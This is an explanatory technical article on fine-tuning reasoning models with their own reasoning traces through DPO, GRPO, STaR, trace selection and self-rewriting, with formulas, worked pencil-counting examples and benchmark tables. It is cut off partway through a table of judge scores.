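# Using a model's own reasoning traces as training data for preference-based fine-tuning

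## What does it mean to train a model on its own reasoning?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Because a trace is ordinary text, it can also serve as training data. Developers sample traces from a model, pick the better ones or produce improved versions, and then train the same model to prefer the better traces to the worse ones. Training text that comes from the model being trained, or from an earlier version of it, is called self-generated data. The practice dates back to 2022, when the aim was to get weak models to reason at all. Since late 2024, much of the work has aimed to shorten traces that reach the right answer but are far too long.

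Take a made-up question. A school buys 15 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 100 pencils. How many remain? Suppose one model answers twice. Its first trace is direct:

> Fifteen boxes of 12 make 180 pencils. 180 − 100 = 80. The answer is 80.

Its second trace re-checks the result three times:

> Fifteen boxes of 12 make 180 pencils. 180 − 100 = 80. Wait, let me check the multiplication: 150 + 30 = 180, yes. Now the subtraction: 80 + 100 = 180, good. Alternatively, 100 pencils fill 8 boxes with 4 over, which leaves 6 boxes and 8 pencils, and 72 + 8 = 80. The answer is 80.

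The two differ because a model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution. A verifier, a program or model that checks whether a final answer is correct, passes both. In mathematics it is often a simple program that compares the answer with a stored one and accepts equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2. It does not check the working. A developer who prefers the first trace to the second therefore needs another way to express that, usually a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected.

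Real traces can be much worse than the invented one. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave the question in their title to QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens, but the model went on to produce 13 separate solutions in 901 tokens, some using binary and Roman numerals.

### What the training losses do with the traces

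Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would use only the direct trace, not the longer one. It trains a model to reproduce a given response token by token. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, given everything before it, and training lowers the sum of these losses.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss that uses both. For a single pair, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is

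$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, assigns to the whole response y. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy, usually of the model before training, and serves as the baseline. Δ(y) measures the change from that baseline as the logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). It is positive if training has made y more probable and negative if training has made y less probable. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.

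The formula comes out of an older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. There, developers fit a reward model r(x, y) to human judgements and then train the language model to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.) The best model under that objective has a known form:

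$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is hard to compute, but both responses to a prompt share it, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then use the standard Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that the first response beats the second with probability σ(difference in rewards). The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

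At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the direct pencil trace and halves that of the long one, with β = 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.63. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and it is largest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

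Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works without pairs. The model writes a group of G responses to one prompt, and each response i receives a reward r_i, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of a response is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

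where std is the standard deviation. Training then maximises

$$J = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ \Big[\,\underset{t}{\text{mean}}\ \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\Big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

The inner mean divides the sum over tokens t by the length of response i, and the outer mean averages over the G responses. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the response. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε for a small constant ε, which limits how far one batch can move the model. D_KL is the KL divergence from a reference model, and β here weights that penalty. With four responses and rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of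 about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73.

### When the text was written, and from what prompt

Offline training uses responses that developers collected once, before training. In online reinforcement learning, the current model generates new responses at every step and is updated using their rewards. Semi-online training lies between the two. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) describes all three with one parameter, s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Online training has s = 1 and offline training has s = ∞; the paper's semi-online runs used 5, 10 or 100. Developers normally run GRPO online. DPO began as an offline method, but its loss doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, so it works at any value of s.

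Whether text is on-policy is a separate matter. Text is on-policy if the model in training would produce it from the prompt alone, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere or was edited. Responses from an offline collection may start out on-policy and become off-policy as the model changes. A rewritten trace can be off-policy from the start, even if the same model wrote every word, because the model had an earlier draft and an editing instruction in its context.

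### Why a correct trace may still need editing

In the group with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, every token in both pencil traces would get the same advantage of 0.58. The words "Wait, let me check" would get as much positive credit as the multiplication that solved the problem. (Dividing by length makes the push on each token of the longer trace smaller, but it stays positive.) *ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) attributes overthinking, the field's name for this surplus reasoning, to rewarding the final answer, which reinforces detours along with the steps that mattered.

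*Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds that detours grow only if they are more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Training makes the tokens in incorrect traces less likely, so a habit equally common in both would gain little on balance. To test whether detours go together with success, Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with GRPO and located the first sentence in each trace from which a program could extract the correct answer. For the same prompts, correct traces repeated their answer more often than incorrect ones did. As training went on, accuracy rose, and words associated with checking became more frequent both before and after the answer first appeared.

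*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result from 960 traces by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Among traces of similar length, the incorrect ones recomputed numbers and contradicted themselves more than the correct ones. Explicit changes of approach were about four times as common in incorrect traces. The two findings are compatible, since the earlier one concerns repeats of a finished answer and this one concerns signs of trouble on hard problems. Uniform credit is a plausible cause of repeatedly confirming an answer, but a weaker explanation for false starts, which GRPO should on average discourage.

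A second gap in the signal appears on easy questions. If the two pencil traces are grouped with two more that also reach 80, all four rewards are 1, and so is their mean. Every numerator in the advantage formula is then 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, and every advantage is 0. The model therefore learns nothing from the group about correctness, which is reasonable, or about the three needless checks.

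If a model answers a prompt correctly every time, there is no incorrect trace to pair with a correct one. Lanchantin and colleagues skip any prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, and report that this removes roughly half of the mathematics samples in each batch. The variant of GRPO in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) likewise keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Yet repetition is common on easy questions. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 3.5 solutions per response from QwQ-32B-Preview on elementary-school problems and 3.2 on competition problems.

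One remedy is a length penalty, a term in the reward that lowers the score of longer responses. It breaks the tie when every response in a group is correct. But it applies to the trace as a whole, and Liu et al. and Wei et al. both object that it cannot separate useful steps from detours. Editing the trace is an attempt to separate them.

### The early methods: right against wrong

Two methods that predate the current generation of reasoning models set the pattern. The first is the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*), from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, about ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each question in a dataset. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process, using the improved model to write the next set of rationales. For questions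 that the model got wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, collected a rationale that argued towards it, and deleted the hint from the training example. They call this step rationalization and describe it as an off-policy estimate. Later rewriting methods also train the model to produce, from the question alone, text that it first wrote with help.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model trained with STaR scored 72.5%. The same model scored 60.0% when trained on answers alone, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone. Rationalization added 3.7 percentage points on CommonsenseQA and 0.6 on GSM8K.

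Zelikman and colleagues acknowledged that filtering by answer can keep bad reasoning. On a five-way multiple-choice question, a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time, and the filter keeps whatever reasoning came with the lucky guess. Sampling more randomly produced more correct answers with bad reasoning behind them, and training on those made the models worse. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as a baseline and notes that STaR often damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

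STaR discards incorrect solutions, whereas *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them as rejected responses. In each round, the model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, wrote 30 solutions per problem. The researchers formed ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. They then trained the model on these pairs using DPO plus a term that keeps up the likelihood of the preferred response. The new model generated the data for the next round. Because some problems had no correct sample, the researchers added the human-written solution to the preferred pool, so the data were not purely self-generated.

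| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with a prompt to reason | 55.6% |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5% |
| STaR, one round | 65.2% |
| Plain DPO on the first round's pairs | 61.8% |
| Iterative method, round 1 | 73.1% |
| Iterative method, round 2 | 78.0% |
| Iterative method, round 3 | 81.1% |
| Iterative method, round 4 | 81.6% |

Fresh data mattered more than the amount of data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, well short of what a second round gave. Accuracy also rose from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Pang and colleagues suggest that their method and SFT differed because fine-tuning on correct solutions alone raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much. The gains had nearly stopped by the fourth round, which they attribute partly to reusing the same questions. These scores are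 dated, since the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that Liu and colleagues started from in 2026 solved 92.4% of GSM8K before they trained it.

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) applies preference training to reasoning traces, but its preferred traces come from human-made datasets rather than from the model itself. It pairs correct solution steps with rejected versions in which each digit is replaced by a random one. With the 11-billion-parameter Falcon2, DPO on these pairs raised GSM8K accuracy from 54.7% to 58.9%, while SFT on the correct steps reached 55.4%. Accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.0% on an algebra test outside the training data and did not change on a science test. *PORT* also tested rejected steps written by a weaker model, with their digits randomised too because a weak model sometimes writes a valid step. This worked less well than corrupting the correct steps directly.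 GSM8K accuracy was 53.7% when a 2-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected steps, slightly below Falcon2's original accuracy, and 56.1% when a 7-billion-parameter model did.

In all of this work, text with a correct answer ranks above text with an error. Neither trace in the pencil pair has an error, so something other than the verifier has to decide which is better.

### Where the better trace comes from, and what it is for

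The easiest way to get training text is to select it from the model's own responses. Chen and colleagues sampled ten responses per problem, discarded the wrong ones, and made a preference pair from the shortest and longest that remained. The shortest averaged 1,051 tokens and the longest 2,259. The selected text is on-policy because the model wrote it from the prompt alone. However, selection is limited to what the model already produces, and even the shortest responses contained 2.5 solutions on average.

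A model can also rewrite the traces it samples. In *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) instruct the model to edit its own trace for organisation, coherence and accuracy, but only when all its first attempts at a question are correct. In that case the advantages in GRPO are zero, so the model would learn nothing from those attempts. Giving rewritten traces a reward of 1 and the originals 0 makes the advantages nonzero.

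The remaining option is to delete parts of the trace. Liu and colleagues remove steps from a correct trace, force the model to answer from what is left, and treat the removed steps as redundant if the answer is still right. Wei and colleagues cut the reasoning that comes after the answer has appeared. The model wrote every remaining sentence, but the first tokens after a cut can be ones it would hardly ever have written at that point.

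Some methods don't use preference pairs. Self-distillation, for example, trains a model to match a copy of itself that is given extra instructions or information, such as a request to be brief.

The most obvious motive is to save computing time, since every token uses some. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that, across five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its eventual answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) covered six models, sampled 16 trial answers at each of a series of points along every trace, and found that 64.3% of tokens came after its reference stopping point. The traces averaged 8,281 tokens. These figures are an upper bound on the waste, and probably a loose one, because they rely on hindsight. A model partway through a problem has no verifier to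 confirm that its first answer is right. Some of the later tokens are checks that would have caught an error if there had been one, and training that removes expressions of doubt may also remove useful checks.

Accuracy is the second motive. Sometimes a trace reaches the right answer, carries on, and ends with a wrong one, which Lee and colleagues call answer drift. GRPO then penalises the whole trace, including the part that solved the problem. Without editing the trace, their method splits it wherever the model commits to an answer, and rewards or penalises each segment according to whether the answer at its end is correct. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 56.95% to 57.48% when they added this to GRPO, and from 58.13% to 59.45% with a GRPO variant that drops the division by length and by standard deviation. With the variant, however, accuracy on AIME 2025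 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%.

The third is readability. Yao and colleagues list the interpretability and oversight of reasoning first among the things that disordered traces damage, ahead of efficiency and final performance. Readability is distinct from faithfulness, which is how far a trace reports what led to the answer, and from monitorability, which is how well a reader or a second model can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its trace. An editor that makes a trace more orderly improves its readability by design, but the instruction to edit doesn't require it to preserve faithfulness or monitorability.

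## How are the better traces picked from a model's own samples?

Methods that select traces without editing them usually sample many for each problem and keep the shortest correct one. Researchers disagree about which trace, if any, to reject and which problems to use.

Suppose a model answers one problem eight times:

| Trace | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
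| Tokens | 500 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,800 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |

The published selection rules would turn these eight traces into quite different training data:

| Rule | Training data |
|---|---|
| SFT on the shortest correct trace | A |
| Correct over incorrect, whatever the length | Any of the 12 pairs that set A, B, C, E, F or G above D or H |
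| Shortest correct over longest correct | A over G |
| Shortest over longest, but only if every trace is correct | None, because D and H are wrong |
| Shorter if correct, longer if incorrect | A over G, and H over D |

### How far plain selection goes

*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tests the SFT rule on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters from five families. These models write worked solutions of a few hundred tokens, much shorter than the traces of reasoning models. Training on the shortest correct solution out of 16 (best-of-N sampling, with N = 16) cut output length by only 12% on average. Length falls roughly with the logarithm of N, so each further cut of the same size multiplies the number of samples needed.

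A few-shot prompt can change what the model samples, because it puts worked examples before the question and the model tends to copy their style. With eight terse examples written by people, a model's ordinary samples were shorter than the shortest correct solution of 256 samples drawn without examples. The most effective version drew 16 samples with terse examples and 16 without, then kept the shortest correct one of the 32. The samples without examples matter on hard problems, where the terse prompt may yield no correct solution. Training then leaves the examples out of the prompt, so the model learns to be brief without them.

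This combination cut output by 30% on average across GSM8K and MATH. Average accuracy held steady, but accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.9% on GSM8K and rose from 46.4% to 47.4% on MATH.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the examples for that version, so some of the style came from outside, but this seems to have helped only slightly. In a simpler set-up with one few-shot sample per problem, GPT-4o's examples led to a 20% cut and the trained model's own examples led to a 17% cut. Training directly on GPT-4o's solutions was clearly worse, with MATH accuracy falling to 40.4%.

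### Which problems to learn from

In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 traces for each of 1,389 competition problems from two reasoning models, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They measured how hard each problem was for the model by its pass rate, the share of correct answers. They kept only the problems with 16 correct answers out of 16, which left 988 for the 7B model, and paired the shortest trace with the longest. They reasoned that a model should keep exploring when a problem is hard for it, and should learn to be brief when no further exploration is needed.

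Hong and colleagues trained with only 400 pairs and 50 updates, using their own preference loss. Sampling and training together took about 10 GPU-hours for the 7B model, compared with 560 or more for the online methods they considered. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the 7B model's output became 54% shorter on average. Its accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48.8% on AIME 2024 and rose by 2.2 points on Minerva-Math. The 1.5B model's output became 57% shorter, and its accuracy changed by less than half a point on every benchmark.

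They also tested whether the choice of problems mattered. On MATH-500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, pairs from always-solved problems cut the 7B model's output by 52%, pairs from sometimes-solved problems by 42%, and pairs from never-solved problems by 26%. Accuracy stayed within a point of the original 92.2% each time. The result for never-solved problems is odd, because every preferred trace there ended in a wrong answer. In such a short training run, the model seems to learn little from the pairs except to write less.

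### When a longer trace should win

Earlier methods applied the same idea to problems of every difficulty, sometimes with large drops in accuracy. In *DAST*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to prefer its shortest correct traces to its longest. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 73.3% to 36.7%, a drop of 11 of the 30 problems. They also ranked traces by the length-penalty reward from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and paired the highest-ranked trace with the lowest. The model trained on those pairs scored 43.3%. Accuracy fell far less when Hong and colleagues trained on similar pairs, but they also used smaller models, a different loss function and much less training, so the choice of easy problems can't be the whole explanation.

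Shen and colleagues' own method gives each problem a token budget that depends on its difficulty:

$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,\bar{L} + (1-p)\,L_{\max}$$

Here p is the pass rate, L̄ is the average length of the correct traces, and L_max is the sampler's cap on trace length. The eight traces above have p = 0.75 and L̄ = 1,333. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the budget is 2,000. If a model never solves a problem, the budget equals the cap.

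Each trace of length L then gets a score based on its relative distance from the budget, λ = (L − L_budget)/L_budget. A correct trace scores 0.5(1 − λ), but never less than 0.1. An incorrect one scores 0.9λ − 0.1, but never more than −0.1.

Trace A scores 0.875 and G scores 0.35, so A ranks above G. Among the wrong traces, D scores −0.46 and H scores −0.1, so the model learns to prefer H, the longer of the two. The idea is that a model should think longer when it is getting a problem wrong.

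An ablation on MATH-500 with a 7B model supports including both kinds of pair. Accuracy was 93.2% before training. Training on only the correct pairs lowered it to 90.0% and shortened output by 60%. Training on only the incorrect pairs raised it to 94.6% but lengthened output by 18%. Training on both gave 93.6% accuracy and 18% shorter output. The 32B model scored 76.7% on AIME 2024 with 36% fewer tokens.

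The AIME results are somewhat uncertain because each model answered the 30 problems only once, and the 7B model's rise from 60% to 70% amounts to three problems. Hong and colleagues tested the released 7B model with 16 samples per problem. Its accuracy was slightly lower than the original model's (50.8% against 51.5%), and its output was 15% longer.

Traces can also be selected during online training. *QLPO* (2026) describes sampling more traces than GRPO needs and filling each group mainly with short correct traces and long incorrect ones. The negative advantages then fall mostly on long incorrect traces, whereas Shen and colleagues reward long incorrect traces over short ones. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) describes a simpler filter that keeps the shortest 8 of 16 responses and sets the advantage of the other 8 to zero.

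### Drawing out brevity the model already has

Few-shot examples can make a model sample shorter traces. Deng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *ConPress* that putting several questions in one prompt also works. Adding "1+1=?" after a mathematics problem shortened the trace for that problem by 43% in a 7B model and 49% in a 4B model, while an instruction to be concise shortened it by about 24%.

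To turn this into training data, Deng and colleagues packed three questions into each prompt, split the output into one trace per question, and kept the shortest correct trace for each. They then used SFT to train the model to produce that trace from its question alone. By the definition given earlier, the text is off-policy, because the model wrote it with other questions in view. They also tested two plain selection rules on the same models. The table gives the average change over five mathematics benchmarks, with accuracy in percentage points:

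| Method | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: tokens | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: accuracy | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on shortest correct | +0.2 | −5.9% | +0.6 | +0.5% |
| DPO, shortest over longest correct | −0.9 | −13.1% | −2.3 | −31.4% |
| ConPress | −0.6 | −48.7% | 0.0 | −33.9% |

On these long traces, SFT on the shortest correct samples barely shortened the output, while SFT on traces from packed prompts cut it by a third to a half. However, the 4B model lost 2.4 points on AIME 2025, the hardest of the five benchmarks.

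Both the reasoning before the first correct answer and the re-checking after it get shorter. On MATH-500, the 7B model used 38% fewer tokens before that answer and 72% fewer after it. Packing questions together without training is a poor substitute, since with three questions per prompt, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K fell by 31 points on average.

The preferred response can also be one with no reasoning trace. In *Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO*, Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained a model, which turns plain questions into database queries, to decide when to reason. For each question, they sampled 16 answers with reasoning and 16 without. If all 16 direct answers were right, they preferred a direct answer, even over a reasoned answer that was also right. If reasoned answers were right more often, they preferred a correct reasoned answer to an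 incorrect direct one. If direct answers were right more often, but not always, they preferred a correct direct answer to an incorrect reasoned one. If the two modes tied, they preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one from the same mode.

After SFT and then DPO on such data, a model that can skip reasoning used 24.6% fewer tokens on one benchmark and 18.3% fewer on another than a model trained in the same two stages to reason every time. That comparison model is weak, because DPO had cut its accuracy on the first benchmark to 69.1%. Compared with a stronger model that always reasons and had only SFT, the selective model used about 25% and 17% fewer tokens. It was also 1.6 and 1.4 points more accurate when each model gave a single answer. It skipped reasoning more often on easy questions. Jang and colleagues warn that when the model wrongly skips reasoning, the resulting error is harder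 to spot.

### Confidence as a further criterion

Length and correctness say nothing about how sure the model was along the way. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, add a measure called self-certainty (SC). It is the KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all possible tokens and the model's own prediction, averaged over the trace. It is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. For two correct traces, with the shorter one preferred, the pair's score is

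$$s = \left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)\big(\text{SC}(y_w) - \text{SC}(y_l)\big)$$

where |y| is a trace's length in tokens. Suppose the self-certainties of traces A, B and G are 14, 17 and 12. A over G scores 0.0032 and B over G scores 0.0043, so the rule favours the 800-token trace over the hesitant 500-token one. For two incorrect traces the rule prefers the longer, as in *DAST*, but reverses the certainty term so that short, confident failures fare worst. At most one pair of each kind per question survives.

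With a 7B model, the method raised MATH-500 accuracy from 91.7% to 93.9% and cut output by 33.5%. Pairing the shortest and longest correct traces shortened output almost as much, but accuracy fell to 89.6%. The full method also uses confidence to weight the loss. When confidence was not used to select pairs, accuracy was 0.9 points lower on MATH-500, 2.2 on AIME 2024 and 3.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Confidence can also be used when accuracy is the only aim. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) report better accuracy than earlier self-training methods on six benchmarks.

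### Preferring more reasoning

The same method can lengthen traces. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, but damaged both during SFT. They had removed the reasoning from a quarter of the 8B model's training examples so that it could still answer directly. The model overlearned this, and 64.5% of its outputs contained no reasoning. Its average score on a Hong Kong and Cantonese benchmark fell by 20.5 points.

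Cheng and colleagues repaired it with DPO on the model's own outputs. They sampled four outputs for each of 60,850 prompts, and an outside model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, graded them on qualities such as whether the reasoning was complete and in Cantonese. The final ranking combined these grades with the length of the reasoning and of the answer, and the preferred output had to have the longer answer. Half of the samples came from a prompt that asked for an extremely detailed response. The grades favored the sample from the plain prompt 54% of the time and the detailed one 20%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, so they relied on the grades.

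After training on 12,204 pairs, the 8B model reasoned on all eight test prompts, and its benchmark average rose from 49.0 to 59.2, recovering about half of what it had lost. But the preference for length made the model worse at following the benchmark's instruction to reply with only the letter of its answer. The share of replies that did so had already dropped from 99% to 70% during SFT, and it fell to 10% after DPO.

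### What selection misses

Any filter that checks only answers can accept lucky guesses, as STaR's did, and choosing the shortest correct trace makes this more likely. Suppose a model guesses without working on one in eight attempts at four-option questions, and a guess is always shorter than a worked solution. A quarter of the guesses are right, so lucky guesses make up 1 in 32 samples. The chance of at least one among 16 samples is 1 − (31/32)^16, or about 40%, and whenever there is one, the shortest correct trace is a lucky guess. Requiring all 16 answers to be correct removes questions the model can't do, but not occasional guesses on questions it can do. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in open-ended mathematics, because few guesses would be the right number.

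Short traces tend to reach the right answer at least as often as long ones. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared ways of choosing among several responses to AIME 2024 problems. Incorrect responses were much longer than correct ones for most models, and taking the answer of the shortest response often beat more complex methods. Hong and colleagues ranked each problem's 16 traces by length and found that the 7B model's accuracy was level across the shortest seven and declined only beyond the tenth. Both results concern final answers, not how often a short trace with the right answer contains sound reasoning.

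Selection also keeps or rejects each trace as a whole. If trace A uses 100 of its 500 tokens on a needless check, none of these rules can remove the check or join A's opening to a better ending from trace B. In Hong and colleagues' data, the preferred traces for always-solved problems still averaged 2,232 tokens. Producing a trace shorter than the shortest sample requires changing the text, and some methods, such as TokenSqueeze, both select and rewrite traces.

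## How does a model rewrite its own reasoning for training?

A model can rewrite a whole trace at once or replace its steps one at a time with shorter wording. Yao and colleagues have the model edit whole traces during GRPO. *TokenSqueeze* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces single steps and then trains the model with a form of DPO. Both methods can roughly halve the length of the output on standard mathematics problems with little change in accuracy, but they start from traces that already reach the right answer. Repairing wrong reasoning is harder, and the methods that try it mostly get help from a stronger model.

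### Rewriting whole traces during GRPO

Yao and colleagues call their method self-rewriting. It builds each group of eight responses in two halves:

1. The model answers a problem four times, and a verifier checks the answers.
2. If any of the four is wrong, the model answers four more times and training continues as in ordinary GRPO.
3. If all four are right, the model edits each trace, under an instruction to keep the core ideas. The prompt includes the trace but not the problem.
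4. The model receives the problem followed by a rewritten trace, and writes a new final answer.
5. The verifier checks the new answers. If all eight are right, the rewritten responses get a reward of 1 and the originals get 0.

With four rewards of 1 and four of 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each rewritten response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1, and each original has −1.

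The originals get a reward of 0 even though their answers are correct, but giving them partial credit would not change the advantages. If they got 0.5, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the advantages would still be 1 and −1. Yao and colleagues instead divide the advantages by five, to 0.2 and −0.2, so that the preference for rewritten text affects training less than the preference for correct answers. Training still lowers the probability of four correct traces. It also gives each token of a rewrite more weight than each token of its original, because GRPO divides by length and the typical rewrite is half as long.

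If a rewrite leads to a wrong answer, the group no longer counts as all correct, and every response gets its ordinary reward. With one failed rewrite, the seven correct responses each have an advantage of 0.38 and the failed one has −2.65. (Yao and colleagues describe the division by five as applying to all samples involved in rewriting, which would shrink these to 0.08 and −0.53.) The three successful rewrites then get no preference over the originals, so the model isn't trained to favor the rewritten style on that problem, at least until it sees the problem again.

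### Scoring text that the model wrote with help

Rewritten text is off-policy, because the model had the original trace in view while writing it. The ratio ρ in GRPO normally corrects for differences between the model that wrote a response and the model in training. Here the difference lies in the prompt. A strict ratio for the rewritten token T_j would be

$$\rho_j = \frac{\pi_\theta(T_j \mid q,\, T_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(T_j \mid e,\, t,\, T_{<j})}$$

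where q is the problem, t the original trace, e the editing instruction and T_{<j} the rewritten text so far. Yao and colleagues print the ratio as π_θ/π_old, without giving the context for either probability, and their appendix on advantages doesn't discuss the question. Their pseudocode passes the problem, traces, answers and rewards to a normal GRPO update. The likeliest reading is that both probabilities depend on the problem alone.

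Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.4 while editing, but only 0.002 when given just the problem. The strict ratio is 0.005, so the token would barely affect training. If both probabilities depend on the problem alone, the ratio starts at 1 and the token counts 200 times as much. That makes the update a biased estimate of the usual reinforcement learning gradient, but the strict ratio would give almost no weight to the wording that rewriting introduced, so the model would learn little from it.

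In effect, each rewritten trace acts as an SFT example with a small positive weight, and each original as one with a small negative weight. Clipping does not fix the mismatch because it does not account for how unlikely the token was to begin with. Yao and colleagues also set the KL penalty to zero. The verifier is the main constraint on the rewrites, along with the small weight.

### Results by model size

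Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (science), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU-Pro (broad multiple-choice knowledge). The table gives averages over the four tests, before and after training. The judge score is another model's rating of the traces, out of 100.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens | Judge score |
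|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.9 → 66.2 | 4,355 → 2,835 | 65.4 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.1 → 76.5 | 4,025 → 2,217 | 67.1 → 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 → 78.8 | 4,243 → 2,293 | 72.1 → 79.3 |

The shortening is large and mostly due to the rewriting, since plain GRPO on the same problems cut length by only 8% to 11%. The changes in accuracy are small enough to be noise. The 1.7B model stayed at 86.0% on MATH-500 and lost between 0.7 and 1.0 points on each of the other three tests, which lie outside its training data. The 4B model's average rose because it gained 2.4 points on GPQA-Diamond, about five of the 198 questions, while its MMLU-Pro score fell by a point.

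Rewriting traces only for problems that the model always solves seems to help. When Yao and colleagues instead rewrote a random half of the samples, the 8B model's accuracy was 77.9%. Rewriting every sample gave 77.8%, with slightly shorter traces than the selective method. Training on a further 10,000 samples shortened the traces again but lowered accuracy somewhat.

The full prompt in Yao and colleagues' appendix lets the model simplify or remove reflective sentences that "bring no significant new ideas". This fairly directly invites cuts, although they stress that they never asked the model to be brief, which is true of the short prompt in their main text. Still, about a tenth of the rewrites were longer than the originals. The ratio of new length to old had two separate peaks, so the model condensed some traces far more than others.

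### What the judge scores measure

The judge, DeepSeek-V3, rated each trace from 1 to 5 on four flaws, with 5 meaning that the flaw is absent. To see what rewriting does before any training, Yao and colleagues had it score Qwen3-8B's original and rewritten traces for 1,000 of the mathematics problems, again on a scale to 100:

| Flaw | Meaning | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | Labouring trivial or irrelevant points | 76.3 | 84.0 |
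| Underthinking | Skipping or oversimplifying hard points | 82.0 | 87.3 |
| Redundant thinking | Repeating a thought without adding to it | 67.9 | 82.1 |
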